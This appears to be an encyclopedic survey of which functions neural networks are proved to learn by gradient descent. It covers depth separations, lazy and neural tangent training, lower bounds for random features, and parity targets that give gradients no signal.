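# Which deep functions neural networks have been proved to learn by gradient descent, and what remains unexplained

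## What it means to learn a deep function by gradient descent

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that fits neural networks with many layers to data. It is used in current systems for image recognition, speech transcription and text generation. The arithmetic inside such a network and the rule that trains it are both elementary, but the proofs that training works cover only a short list of restricted problems. Mathematicians have also proved that training fails on some other problems. For most uses of deep networks, the evidence that training works is experimental.

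### Networks, targets and training

A neural network passes its input, a list of d numbers, through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the number of neurons in a layer.

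Even tiny problems can need more than one layer. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, give the standard example of exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. A single on-off neuron splits the plane along a straight line, and no straight line separates the two cases. Two neurons that compute OR and NAND, followed by a third that computes the AND of their results, solve the problem exactly. Most authors would describe this as a two-layer network: one hidden layer, then an output. (Mukherjee and Talukdar count only the hidden layers, so the same network has one layer in their survey.)

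In supervised learning, a network learns from examples, each pairing an input with its correct output, or label. The unknown rule that produced the labels is the target function, and training aims to make the network reproduce it. Training error is the network's error on these examples, and test error is its error on new inputs from the same source. Test error is the one that matters, because a network that has memorised its examples has no training error but may still do no better than guessing on new inputs.

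Training usually starts from random weights. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, giving the rate at which the error would rise if that weight increased a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope,

new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

where η is the step size, and then computes the gradient again at the new position. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, because a pass over all the data for every step would cost too much. Either way the procedure depends on local slopes. If the error is almost flat around the starting point, the weights barely move, however good a solution exists elsewhere.

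Theorists call a family of targets efficiently learnable if some procedure can reach any chosen small error with data and computing time that grow polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input size d. (Both may also grow polynomially as the permitted error shrinks.) For example, a method that needs d^3 steps and one that needs 2^d steps are nearly equal at d = 10, with 1,000 and 1,024 steps. At d = 100, the first needs a million steps and the second about 10^30. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the first would take a thousandth of a second and the second some 40 trillion years. The definition is loose, since d^20 also counts as polynomial, but it excludes methods like the second, which are impractical on an input the size of a photograph.

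### Representation, data and search

The claim that a deep network "can learn" a function combines three questions: whether a network of reasonable size can represent the function, whether the available examples determine it, and whether gradient descent finds the right weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, treats these separately, as approximation, generalization and optimization.

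In the question about representation, the words "of reasonable size" matter most. Mukherjee and Talukdar review theorems from around 1990 which established that a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if it is wide enough, but that width can be very large. One direct construction, with two hidden layers, cuts the input space into small cubes of side δ and uses on the order of (1/δ)^d neurons, where d is the number of inputs. With ten cubes to a side and 100 inputs, that is about 10^100 neurons.

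If a network of polynomial size represents the target, polynomially many examples are, in principle, enough data to learn it. The number needed depends on the VC dimension of the class of networks, which is the largest number of points on which those networks can produce every possible labelling. Bartlett and Harvey (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that for ReLU networks with W weights and L layers, the VC dimension is at most of order W·L·log W. With enough examples relative to this bound, any network of the same shape that fits them all will very probably also do well on new inputs. This argument is less useful for today's very large networks, which can have more weights than examples. It also assumes that we have already found a network that fits the examples, and a blind search through the possible weights takes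 exponential time.

Most of the difficulty is in the remaining question, search. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) points out that most approximation theorems establish only that a good model exists, and it is not clear that minimising the error on a training set will lead to it. The three questions also cannot be settled separately and the answers then combined. For example, making a network much wider often makes the search easier but weakens the guarantee that comes from counting weights. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) therefore argues that any guarantee for gradient descent has to control the approximation, generalization and optimization errors at the same time.

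### The triangle wave

The cleanest demonstration of what depth adds to representation is a construction on a single input between 0 and 1, which Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, built from the tent map:

T(x) = 2x for x up to 1/2, and T(x) = 2(1 − x) for x above 1/2.

The graph of T rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Three ReLU neurons in two layers compute T, since T(x) = ReLU(2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)) on this interval.

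Applying the map twice produces two tents. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces a complete tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, T(x) falls back from 1 to 0, and T(T(x)) traces another. Each further application doubles the number of peaks and adds only two layers to the network, with at most two neurons per layer, so k applications give a triangle wave with 2^(k−1) peaks.

Counting straight pieces shows that a shallow network cannot match the deep one. Adding a function with p pieces to one with q pieces gives at most p + q pieces, while composing them can give pq. A ReLU network with l layers of m neurons therefore has at most (2m)^l pieces, a bound that grows polynomially with width but exponentially with depth. Telgarsky then took 2^k evenly spaced points with labels alternating between 0 and 1, which the triangle wave fits perfectly. A function with t pieces can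 cross the level 1/2 at most 2t − 1 times, so it divides the points into at most 2t consecutive groups and gives every point in a group the same label. In any group of three or more points, at least a third of those labels are wrong.

For k = 43, a network of 86 layers with at most two neurons per layer makes no errors, while a two-layer network with 524,288 neurons per layer gets at least a sixth of the points wrong.

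*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended this result from error on a finite set of points to average error over a cube of inputs. For every k, there is a ReLU network with 2k^3 + 8 layers and 3k^3 + 12 neurons that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k neurons can approximate with average error below 1/64.

Theorems like these are called depth separations. The triangle wave separates very deep networks from much shallower ones, but Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, showed that a single extra layer can matter as much. They constructed a function of d inputs that depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. A three-layer network can approximate it with width polynomial in d, because the first layer can compute the squares of the inputs, whose sum is the squared distance, and the next can apply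 a one-dimensional function to that sum. A two-layer network needs width exponential in d to get its error below a certain constant. Daniely (2017), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks*, gave a much shorter proof of depth separation for functions of the inner product of two points on a sphere, such as sin(πd^3⟨x, x′⟩), under a mild limit on the size of the shallow network's weights.

For about ten years, nobody could prove an exponential gap between two fixed depths when the shallower network had at least three layers. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) proves one for every pair of neighbouring depths. The construction uses data exponentially far from the origin or, after rescaling, an exponentially steep target. The triangle wave is also exponentially steep, with slopes of 2^k. Whether such gaps exist for less steep functions is an open question.

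All of this concerns only what networks can represent. In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (2019), Malach and Shalev-Shwartz advise taking any depth separation that ignores training "with a grain of salt". The triangle wave supports their caution. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues later proved in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) that gradient descent cannot learn it.

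### How deep a target is

A deep target is a function built by composing many simple functions. The same function can have both a deep description and a shallow one, so a measure of its depth shouldn't depend on how it is written. Complexity theory defines depth using circuits. A circuit is a diagram of simple operations, called gates, each of which works on the inputs or on the results of earlier gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain from input to output. A neural network is a circuit whose gates are neurons. The depth of a target is the depth of the shallowest polynomial-size circuit that computes it. Without the size limit, this measure would be useless, because a sufficiently wide two-layer network can approximate any continuous function.

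Whether a function counts as deep depends on which gates are allowed. Parity on d binary inputs is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Circuits of and, or and not gates cannot compute it at constant depth and polynomial size, but Eldan and Shamir note that a two-layer network can, with d + 1 on-off neurons. Neuron i switches on when at least i inputs are 1, and the output adds and subtracts the neurons alternately, so that everything cancels except a final 1 when the count is odd. Parity is therefore shallow for neural networks, but it is also a standard hard case for gradient learning, so depth is not a measure of how hard a function is to learn.

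Three rates of growth in depth matter here. At constant depth, the number of layers stays the same however long the input gets. Logarithmic depth is typical of knockout tournaments. For example, the largest of 1,024 numbers can be found by comparing them in pairs, keeping the winners and repeating. This takes ten rounds, and doubling the number of inputs adds one more. At polynomial depth, the number of layers grows like a power of d, as in a long calculation where each step needs the result of the step before.

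According to *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026), circuits of logarithmic depth can compute every family of functions previously proved learnable, and depth two is enough for all but one. The paper's own family reaches polynomial depth, with the help of training labels for intermediate steps as well as for the final answer. Polynomial depth is the limit for any efficient learner. A circuit has at least as many gates as its depth, so a function that needed more than polynomial depth would also need more than polynomial size, and the learned predictor would take too long to evaluate.

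It is widely believed, but not proved, that some polynomial-size circuits cannot be reduced to constant depth while keeping their size polynomial. Safran points out that this separation between polynomial and constant depth is still unproved for threshold circuits, which are networks of on-off neurons with binary inputs.

### Three kinds of result

Some theorems about training concern fixed features. The inner weights stay at or very near their random starting values, so training in effect only adjusts how a fixed list of features is combined. A negative theorem of this kind gives a target function that no list of polynomial length can approximate. It limits fixed-feature training, and it also limits what can be proved by showing that the weights hardly move, which is how many proofs that deep networks train successfully work. It does not limit networks whose inner layers change substantially.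 For example, Malach and colleagues mention that fixed-feature methods cannot efficiently approximate a single ReLU neuron, while gradient training of a two-layer network learns it.

A limit on gradient learning itself is a much stronger kind of claim. Theorists typically prove one by showing that the gradient carries almost no information about the target, so the error barely changes after polynomially many steps, even if the network could represent the target exactly. Each proof still assumes a particular version of the algorithm and a particular way of choosing the starting weights, and a result about exact gradients may not apply to SGD on single examples.

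Each positive theorem specifies a family of targets, an input distribution, a network and a training procedure, and proves that polynomial data and time are enough to learn the targets. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi et al., 2026) observes that most such theorems still deal with networks of two or three layers. Guarantees for deeper networks whose weights move substantially during training are rare, and they often rely on heavily modified algorithms or on access to intermediate information.

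Only a few deep functions have been proved learnable by gradient descent, but it may be able to learn others. For example, other researchers introduced the family that Ren and colleagues study in 2024 and conjectured, from experiments and heuristic arguments, that deep networks learn it efficiently. The proof came two years later. For other functions, no one has proved either that networks can learn them or that they can't. Malach and colleagues leave open whether networks of three or more layers can learn the functions of Eldan and Shamir, or those in Daniely's 2017 paper, to arbitrary accuracy.

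## Training with fixed random features: what it learns and what it misses

When the weights barely move during training, a network behaves like a linear model, which mathematicians understand well. Proofs that rely on this cover networks with many layers and, in some cases, any distribution of inputs. But the functions they show to be efficiently learnable are much simpler than the networks, mostly polynomials of low degree.

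### The linear approximation

Collect all the weights of a network in one list θ, and let θ⁰ be their random starting values. If training moves the weights only slightly, the output on an input x is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ⁰) + Σ_j (θ_j − θ_j⁰) · s_j(x),

where s_j(x) is the rate at which the output rises with weight j at the starting point. Each s_j may be a complicated function of x, but the random start settles all of them before training begins. Training only chooses the multipliers θ_j − θ_j⁰. With squared error this is ordinary linear regression on a fixed list of features, so there are no poor local minima where gradient descent could get stuck.

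A two-layer network with N hidden neurons computes

f(x) = a_1·σ(⟨w_1, x⟩) + … + a_N·σ(⟨w_N, x⟩),

where σ is the activation (the nonlinear function that each neuron applies), w_i lists the d input weights of neuron i, and ⟨w_i, x⟩ is the weighted sum of the inputs. The slope for an output weight a_i is σ(⟨w_i⁰, x⟩), which is just the output of neuron i at the start. Training only the output weights therefore gives the random features model, with N features. The slope for the kth input weight of neuron i is a_i⁰·x_k·σ′(⟨w_i⁰, x⟩), where σ′ is the derivative of σ. These N·d slopes are the features of the neural tangent model. (Some authors use that name for both lists together.)

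For ReLU neurons, σ′ is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so each tangent feature is one coordinate of the input, switched on or off by a random neuron. As Yehudai and Shamir (2019) describe in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, many proofs use the fact that a ReLU neuron's output is exactly linear in its weights as long as the neuron stays on for a given example. These proofs show that only a few neurons switch on or off during a limited number of training steps, and then analyse the network as if none did.

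A wide network can fit its data while its weights barely move, because many small movements add up. If the output of a network with N neurons is multiplied by 1/√N, and each neuron moves by about 1/√N in a helpful direction, then each one changes the output by about 1/√N × 1/√N = 1/N, and all N together change it by about 1. The error of the linear approximation depends on the square of each movement, so it totals about N × 1/√N × 1/N = 1/√N, which vanishes as the network gets wider. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, give a precise form of the condition that this requires, namely that the slopes of the output with respect to the weights change slowly compared with the distance the weights have to travel. Under conditions of this kind, the training error falls to zero exponentially fast. They call such training lazy, a term from earlier work.

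Kernel methods are the limit of training with fixed random features as the number of features goes to infinity. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are by averaging the product of their features over all the random neurons that could be drawn. Given n examples, a kernel method returns a function of the form α_1·K(x, x_1) + … + α_n·K(x, x_n), so it uses at most n features, one for each training input. Each function the kernel can express has a norm, which is large if the function needs large coefficients. According to Daniely's *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, a finite network with about M²/ε² random features can approximate a function of norm M to error ε.

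### What fixed features can learn

Daniely (2017), in *SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network*, proved that ordinary SGD, applied to every layer of a network at once, learns a family of functions in polynomial time. To Daniely's knowledge, nobody had proved this for the standard algorithm on networks of more than two layers. The conjugate kernel of the title is the similarity between two inputs at the last hidden layer of an infinitely wide network with random weights. It can be worked out one layer at a time. If two inputs have similarity c at one layer, their similarity at the next is the average of σ(X)σ(Y), where X and Y are standard Gaussian variables with correlation c. (This leaves out the constants that neurons add.)

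The theorem compares SGD with the best function whose norm under this kernel is at most M. If the network is wide enough, the step size is small enough and the output weights start at zero, then at some point during training SGD's expected error is within ε of that function's error. For fully connected networks with up to about log d layers, the required width and number of steps are polynomial in d, M and 1/ε. The inputs can follow any distribution.

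The proof first shows that some setting of the output weights gives a good predictor at the random initialization. If SGD trained only the output layer, it could easily find this setting, because the problem would be convex and have no suboptimal local minima. But SGD also changes the lower layers, which could spoil the features that setting depends on. Daniely bounds the gradient in the lower layers and shows that, with the chosen step size, they change too slowly to matter, so the same output weights remain good throughout training.

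The functions this covers include all polynomials of constant degree with polynomially bounded coefficients. Daniely uses this to show that SGD learns several families of logical rules, such as an AND of any number of conditions, or an OR of a constant number of ANDs. These make up a considerable fraction of the families known to be learnable in polynomial time by any method. SGD can also learn any continuous function this way, but not necessarily in polynomial time.

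Depth adds little to this result. A network with log d layers provably learns a polynomial of constant degree, but so does a network with two, and the result does not show that a deep target can be learned. Daniely also points out that the learnable class is small. A two-layer ReLU network with d inputs and d hidden neurons can express a class of functions that takes on the order of d² examples to learn, while the class that the theorem guarantees takes only about d^(1/3). At d = 1,000, ignoring constants, the first class takes a million examples and the second takes ten.

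Yehudai and Shamir give a self-contained version for two-layer networks, with explicit constants. The inputs have length at most 1, the labels are +1 or −1, and σ has a Taylor series that includes every degree appearing in the target. SGD then does almost as well as the best polynomial of degree k with coefficients of at most α. Their argument has the same first stage as Daniely's: for limited training with small steps, SGD on the whole network competes with the best combination of random features. They then show that a large random sample of neurons can imitate an average over all possible neurons, with an error that shrinks like 1/√N, and that a suitable weighted average of neurons equals any given polynomial of degree k. The weights in this average can be as large as

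β = α^k · (A/a)^k · (12d)^(2k²),

where a and A are lower and upper bounds on the first k Taylor coefficients of σ.

The number of steps grows like β² and the width like β⁶, so the width contains the factor (12d)^(12k²). For a quadratic polynomial on 100 inputs, this factor alone is about 10^148. The bound is polynomial in d for each fixed k, so it meets the definition of efficient learning, but no one could build a network that wide. The bound is this large because of the proof technique, and much smaller networks are enough in settings where theorists have calculated the width exactly.

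### How many features a target needs

Some growth with the degree is unavoidable, and the reason is a short piece of linear algebra. Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, sets it out for any method that fixes its features before seeing the labels. Take T possible targets, each with mean square 1 and all uncorrelated with one another. Any single direction in the space of features can be correlated with some of them, but its squared correlations with all T add up to at most 1. A list of r features spans at most r directions, which together account for at most r out of a total of T. If the average squared error over the targets is ε, then

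r ≥ (1 − ε)·T.

A kernel method uses at most one feature per example, so the same bound applies to the number of examples it needs. This bound can grow quickly for parities, because parities of different sets of variables are uncorrelated when the inputs are uniformly random. There are 161,700 parities of three variables out of 100, so a kernel method needs at least 145,530 examples to learn all of them to a squared error of 0.1. For parities of ten variables, it needs more than 10^13. The same bound holds even if the kernel method can choose its own inputs, provided it chooses them all before seeing any label. Hsu notes that other algorithms can use this freedom to learn every parity in polynomial time, even with noisy labels.

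A bound of this type applies to a whole family of targets, because any single target is trivial to learn if the list of features happens to contain it. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved a result that holds for each target separately, for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions. With unlimited data and a number of neurons N between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), but not too close to either, random features do exactly as well as the best polynomial of degree ℓ. The neural tangent model, which has d times as many parameters, does as well as the best polynomial of degree ℓ + 1. With unlimited width and n examples, where n lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), kernel methods can do no better than the best polynomial of degree ℓ.

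These thresholds match a simple count. A polynomial of degree ℓ in d variables has roughly d^ℓ/ℓ! coefficients of the highest degree, and a method whose features favour no particular direction has to fit all of them, even if the target uses only a few. Quadratic polynomials on 100 inputs therefore need somewhat more than 100² = 10,000 random neurons when the inputs are uniform on the sphere, far below Yehudai and Shamir's 10^148. (Their theorem allows any inputs of bounded length, so the two numbers are not for the same problem.)

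The kernel result covers every kernel that depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide, fully connected network has this property at any depth, given the usual Gaussian starting weights. So in the lazy regime, adding layers does not raise the degree of polynomial that the network can learn from a given number of examples, at least for inputs on the sphere.

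Their simulations show the effect at moderate sizes. With 20 to 100 inputs, random features did no better than a constant at predicting a quadratic target, the sum of the squares of half the inputs minus the sum of the squares of the other half. The neural tangent model learned this quadratic but did no better than a constant on a cubic target, Σ(x_i³ − 3x_i). The researchers confirmed that a network of ordinary size can represent the cubic. They pointed each neuron along one of the input axes and fitted only the output weights. Because they used knowledge of the target to choose those directions, the result shows that a good network exists but not whether gradient descent would find it.

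### A single neuron

Fixed features are well suited to polynomials. But as mentioned earlier, Yehudai and Shamir proved that fixed features cannot efficiently approximate a single ReLU neuron, even though it seems simpler than a polynomial, with only d weights and a constant called the bias.

Random features can fail even on a linear target. Suppose the target is ⟨w\*, x⟩, with w\* of length 1, and the features are ⟨w_1, x⟩, …, ⟨w_r, x⟩ for random directions w_i. Any linear combination of these features is a linear function whose weight vector lies in the span of the w_i. If r is at most d/2, the span covers at most half of the dimensions. Since the w_i are chosen independently of w\*, a large part of w\* almost certainly lies outside the span, and the squared error is then at least 1/4. With d random directions, the features can represent any linear target, but a neuron requires many more.

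In the full theorem, the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions and the target is ReLU(⟨w\*, x⟩ + b\*). The weight vector w\* has norm d³, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and b\* is at most 6d⁴ + 1 in size. (The paper's introduction gives the norm as d², but the theorems in the corrected version use d³.) The learner draws r features f_1, …, f_r without knowing the target, and may then choose the best possible coefficients u_1, …, u_r. If the mean squared error is at most 1/50, then with high probability

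r · max|u_i| ≥ exp(c·d) / (200·d⁴)

for some positive constant c. Either the number of features or the largest coefficient must be exponential in d.

The theorem has two versions. The first covers features that multiply the input by a random matrix and then apply any function, which includes randomly initialised networks of any depth. For every w\* of the given norm, there is a bias for which the bound holds. The second version allows features from any distribution, including kernel and neural tangent features, but shows only that some w\* is hard. Both versions require that the features themselves not be exponentially large.

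The proof uses a zigzag wave, built by adding about 6d² ReLU neurons that share a weight vector w but have different biases. The wave rises and falls repeatedly along the direction of w. If w has norm d and a random direction, the wave's squared correlation with any function fixed in advance is, on average, exponentially small in d. Intuitively, a fixed function can rise and fall in step with fast waves in at most a few of the available directions. A combination of r features with moderate coefficients is therefore also nearly uncorrelated with a typical wave and cannot approximate it.

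But the wave is a sum of neurons, so if the features could approximate every neuron accurately enough, adding the approximations would give a good approximation to the wave. The features must therefore fail to reach that accuracy for at least one neuron. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of Gaussian inputs, so in the first version of the theorem the result for one direction w\* extends to every direction. At this stage the neurons have norm d, and the lower bound on the error shrinks as d grows. Multiplying everything by d² gives a fixed lower bound of 1/50 for neurons of norm d³.

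That last step makes the theorem less dramatic than it first appears, because the neuron's output is so large. Without a bias, a neuron of norm d³ has a mean squared output of d⁶/2, which is 5 × 10^11 at d = 100. An error of 1/50 is about 4 parts in 10^14 of that, and a moderate bias does not change the comparison much. Yehudai and Shamir state the trade-off between the norm of the weights and the error. For weights of norm α·d, the exponential bound applies to errors below α/(50d²), which at norm 1 means errors below 1/(50d³).

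Misiakiewicz and Montanari analyse the case where the neuron's weight vector has norm 1, the permitted error is fixed and the inputs lie on the sphere. With fewer than about d^(ℓ+1) examples, a linearised network's error is at least that of the best polynomial of degree ℓ. For a ReLU without a bias, their formula gives a mean squared error of about 0.011 for the best quadratic, which is 2.3% of the neuron's mean square, and 0.005 for the best polynomial of degree four. The quadratic's error is already below the threshold of 1/50, and fixed features can fit a quadratic with slightly more than d² neurons and examples. The exponential bound therefore depends on large weights or a very small permitted error.

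Even so, fixed features do not learn the unit-norm neuron efficiently. The part of a ReLU they fail to capture shrinks slowly with the degree ℓ, roughly like ℓ^(−3/2), so halving the error requires raising the degree by about 60%. Because the number of examples needed grows as d raised to that degree, no fixed power of d is enough for every target error. By contrast, Misiakiewicz and Montanari cite a proof that gradient descent on a network of one neuron learns a one-neuron target from about d·log d examples, if the activation is smooth, bounded and strictly increasing. With n examples, its error falls roughly as √(d/n), ignoring a logarithmic factor.

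Yehudai and Shamir's comparison also has a small mismatch. Their lower bound needs a bias in the target, but most of the proofs they cite that gradient descent learns a single ReLU neuron leave the bias out. They did not expect this to be a real obstacle.

The condition on the coefficients was a more serious gap, because a modest number of features with enormous coefficients might still have succeeded. Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that they could not, and Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) proved it in *Approximate is Good Enough*. They showed that approximating every ReLU neuron in the class requires exponentially many features in d, however the features are drawn and whatever the size of their coefficients. They first find exponentially many functions with very small correlations between them, then use a counting argument much like Hsu's. Their result removes the restriction on the learner's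 coefficients, but it still depends on large weights in the target, with norm up to order d³.

Kamath and colleagues also studied learners that only have to get a yes-or-no answer right, rather than achieve a small squared error. In one of their examples, the label is one of the d binary inputs, and the learner has to discover which. A learner that tries every input needs about log d examples in total, but any method with fixed features needs a number proportional to d. The gap is exponential, though d examples is still manageable.

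A gap large enough to make fixed features impractical would be much harder to prove when error is measured as the fraction of wrong answers. Kamath and colleagues show that if some explicit family of targets required more than polynomially many features even to get most answers right, then certain two-layer circuits of on-off neurons would need more than polynomial size to compute that family. Complexity theorists have tried for decades to prove a result like that, and the best lower bound known when the paper appeared was about d^1.5. The result that kernel methods need about 2^d examples for parity is therefore about squared error, and nobody has proved the equivalent for the fraction of wrong answers.

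### Quadratic targets

Exponential lower bounds do not show what a trained network does differently. For that, the most informative case is one where exact formulas exist for fixed features and for full training side by side. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, found such formulas for quadratic targets,

f(x) = x′Bx + constant,

where x is a standard Gaussian vector with d entries and B is a symmetric d × d matrix. After a suitable rotation of the axes, x′Bx becomes λ_1·z_1² + … + λ_d·z_d². The new axes are the eigendirections of B, and the numbers λ_i, its eigenvalues, say how much each direction matters.

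Their networks have N neurons that square their input. The researchers let N and d grow together so that N/d approaches a fixed ratio ρ, and assume unlimited data. The error of each method, as a fraction of the error of a constant guess, depends on B through its eigenvalues. Define

τ = (Σλ_i)² / (d·Σλ_i²),

which is 1 if all the eigenvalues are equal and close to 0 if a few dominate. Then:

- with random features, the error is 1 − τ·ρ/(1 + ρ);
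- with the neural tangent model, it is (1 − ρ)² + ρ(1 − ρ)·τ for ρ below 1, and 0 from there on;
- with full training, it is the share of Σλ_i² that remains after removing the N largest eigenvalues.

The formula for full training assumes that B has no negative eigenvalues, because the output weights stay fixed at 1 and a sum of squares can't be negative.

Suppose a tenth of the eigenvalues are 1 and the rest are 0. Then Σλ_i and Σλ_i² are both d/10, so τ = (d/10)²/(d · d/10) = 0.1. With half as many neurons as inputs, ρ = 0.5, random features have an error of 1 − 0.1/3 ≈ 0.967 and the neural tangent model has an error of 0.25 + 0.025 = 0.275. Full training has zero error, since d/10 neurons are enough to cover every direction with a nonzero eigenvalue. Other values of ρ give the following errors for the same target.

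| Neurons per input (ρ) | Random features | Neural tangent | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.995 | 0.907 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.991 | 0.819 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.967 | 0.275 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0 | 0 |

These differences come from the matrices that each method can build. Random features can only form weighted sums of N random squares, ⟨w_i, x⟩². When N is proportional to d, these sums have far too few terms to match the d(d + 1)/2 separate entries of B, so they capture only the average eigenvalue, which multiplies the squared length of x. The neural tangent model can multiply each random projection ⟨w_i, x⟩ by any linear function of x, so it can fit every part of B that involves at least one of its N directions. It misses the part of B that lies entirely in the other d − N dimensions, which explains the factor (1 − ρ)². Full training rotates the neurons themselves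 and ends with the N leading eigendirections of B, the best possible choice for a network of that size.

Changing the distribution of the random weights confirms that the choice of directions is what matters. If the neurons' weights come from a distribution whose spread matches B, rather than one that treats all directions alike, the error becomes τ/(τ + ρ). In the example with ρ = 0.5, it falls from 0.967 to 0.167. However, setting up such a distribution requires already knowing B.

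Ghorbani and colleagues checked the formulas by simulation with d = 450 and between 45 and 4,500 neurons. They drew the eigenvalues of B from an exponential distribution, for which τ is about 0.5. At ρ = 0.5, the formulas give errors of about 0.83 for random features, 0.375 for the neural tangent model and 0.03 for full training. They trained the tangent model and the full network for 200,000 steps of SGD with 100 examples per step. The measured errors agreed closely with the predicted curves.

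For quadratic targets, the advantage of full training over the neural tangent model disappears once N exceeds d, because the random directions then span the whole space and both methods reach zero error. Quadratic targets are the most favourable case for the tangent model, and the researchers expected a gap to persist in wider networks for polynomials of higher degree. Their companion paper proves that the tangent model with N proportional to d cannot fit the cubic and higher-degree parts of a target on the sphere. Confirming the gap would also require a proof that full training does fit those parts.

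The theorem on full training also does not guarantee efficient learning. It assumes SGD with vanishingly small steps, a fresh example at each step and unlimited time. The proof shows that wherever the gradient is close to zero away from the best solution, some direction reduces the error, but it gives no estimate of how long training takes. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) provides part of that estimate for the same kind of network. It finds that random starting weights lie close to a saddle point, a flat spot from which the error falls in some directions and rises in others. SGD therefore spends a time of order log d on a plateau before the error drops sharply. The analysis extends to networks whose width is comparable to d.

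The second problem Ghorbani and colleagues studied is to distinguish two classes of Gaussian inputs that differ only in how far they spread in each direction. The methods rank in the same order as before, again because the best fully adjustable network uses the directions in which the classes differ most, while the fixed-feature methods use random ones. Ghorbani and colleagues calculated the smallest error a network could achieve on this problem but did not prove that SGD achieves it.

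All of these targets are shallow. A single neuron is a network of depth one, and a quadratic function needs one hidden layer of squaring neurons. They are hard to learn with fixed features because they depend on particular directions in the input, not because they require many steps of computation. The same kind of counting gives lower bounds for deeper targets, such as compositions of two functions and stacks of quadratic functions, but those bounds also apply only to the linearised model, not to networks whose inner weights change during training.

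### Wide networks that are not lazy

A network with one neuron learns a one-neuron target from about d·log d examples. A very wide network behaves like its neural tangent model, which cannot learn the same target to high accuracy from any polynomial number of examples. Together, these results seem to imply the absurd conclusion that adding neurons makes a network worse at learning.

Misiakiewicz and Montanari trace the paradox to the claim that wide networks are always lazy. Whether they are lazy depends on how the output is scaled. In the earlier calculation, the output carried a factor of 1/√N, and the neurons could fit the data by moving only about 1/√N. If the factor is 1/N instead, known as the mean-field scaling, movements of that size change the output by only N × 1/N × 1/√N = 1/√N, which is negligible in a wide network. To fit the data, the neurons have to move by an amount that does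 not shrink as N grows, and the linear approximation breaks down. An infinitely wide network with this scaling can therefore still learn features, which resolves the paradox.

Laziness therefore results from the scaling, the starting weights and the step size, all of which a designer can choose. The scaling that makes the proofs easiest also prevents the network from learning features. A network in the lazy regime does not have to be extremely wide to behave like its infinite-width limit. Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe a theorem, for inputs on the sphere, in which the neural tangent model matches the corresponding kernel method once the number of parameters, N·d, exceeds the number of examples by a logarithmic factor.

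The evidence is mixed on whether networks in practical use are close to lazy. Daniely cites experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in which the conjugate kernel of a convolutional network performed nearly as well as the trained network. Misiakiewicz and Montanari also mention settings where the linear theory describes real training well. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the answer depends on the distribution of the data, the target and the number of examples. Their theorems assume inputs that spread evenly in every direction. Under that assumption, fixed features that favour no direction are especially wasteful when the target depends on only a few directions.

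## Targets that give gradient descent no signal

Gradient descent fails to learn some targets with any network of polynomial size, even when it trains every layer. The gradient is almost the same whichever target produced the labels, so following it does not lead towards the right one. Bad local minima are usually not the cause.

### Parities

Suppose every input is +1 or −1, uniformly at random, and the label is the product of k of them. This product is the parity h_S, where S is the unknown set of k relevant inputs. A network with output p(x) trains on the squared error, the average of ½(p(x) − h_S(x))². The slope of this error for weight j is

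average of p(x)·s_j(x) − average of h_S(x)·s_j(x),

where s_j(x) is again the rate at which the output rises with weight j, but at the current weights rather than the starting ones. Only the average involving h_S depends on the target. Everything the slope reveals about S is therefore in one number, the correlation between h_S and s_j.

That number is tiny for most sets S, because parities are uncorrelated with one another. If we multiply the parities of two different sets, every input that belongs to both is squared, which gives 1. The product is therefore the parity of the inputs that belong to exactly one of the sets, and its average is zero. As in Hsu's argument about fixed features, the squared correlations of s_j with N uncorrelated targets add up to at most the mean square of s_j, so their average is at most 1/N of that mean square.

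There are N ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose ten relevant inputs out of 100. If s_j has mean square 1, its typical correlation with the target is at most 1/√N, or about 2.4 × 10^(−7). An average over B random examples has a random error of about 1/√B, so a training step would need about N examples to distinguish this correlation from the noise. The gradient therefore offers no real advantage over trying the sets one by one.

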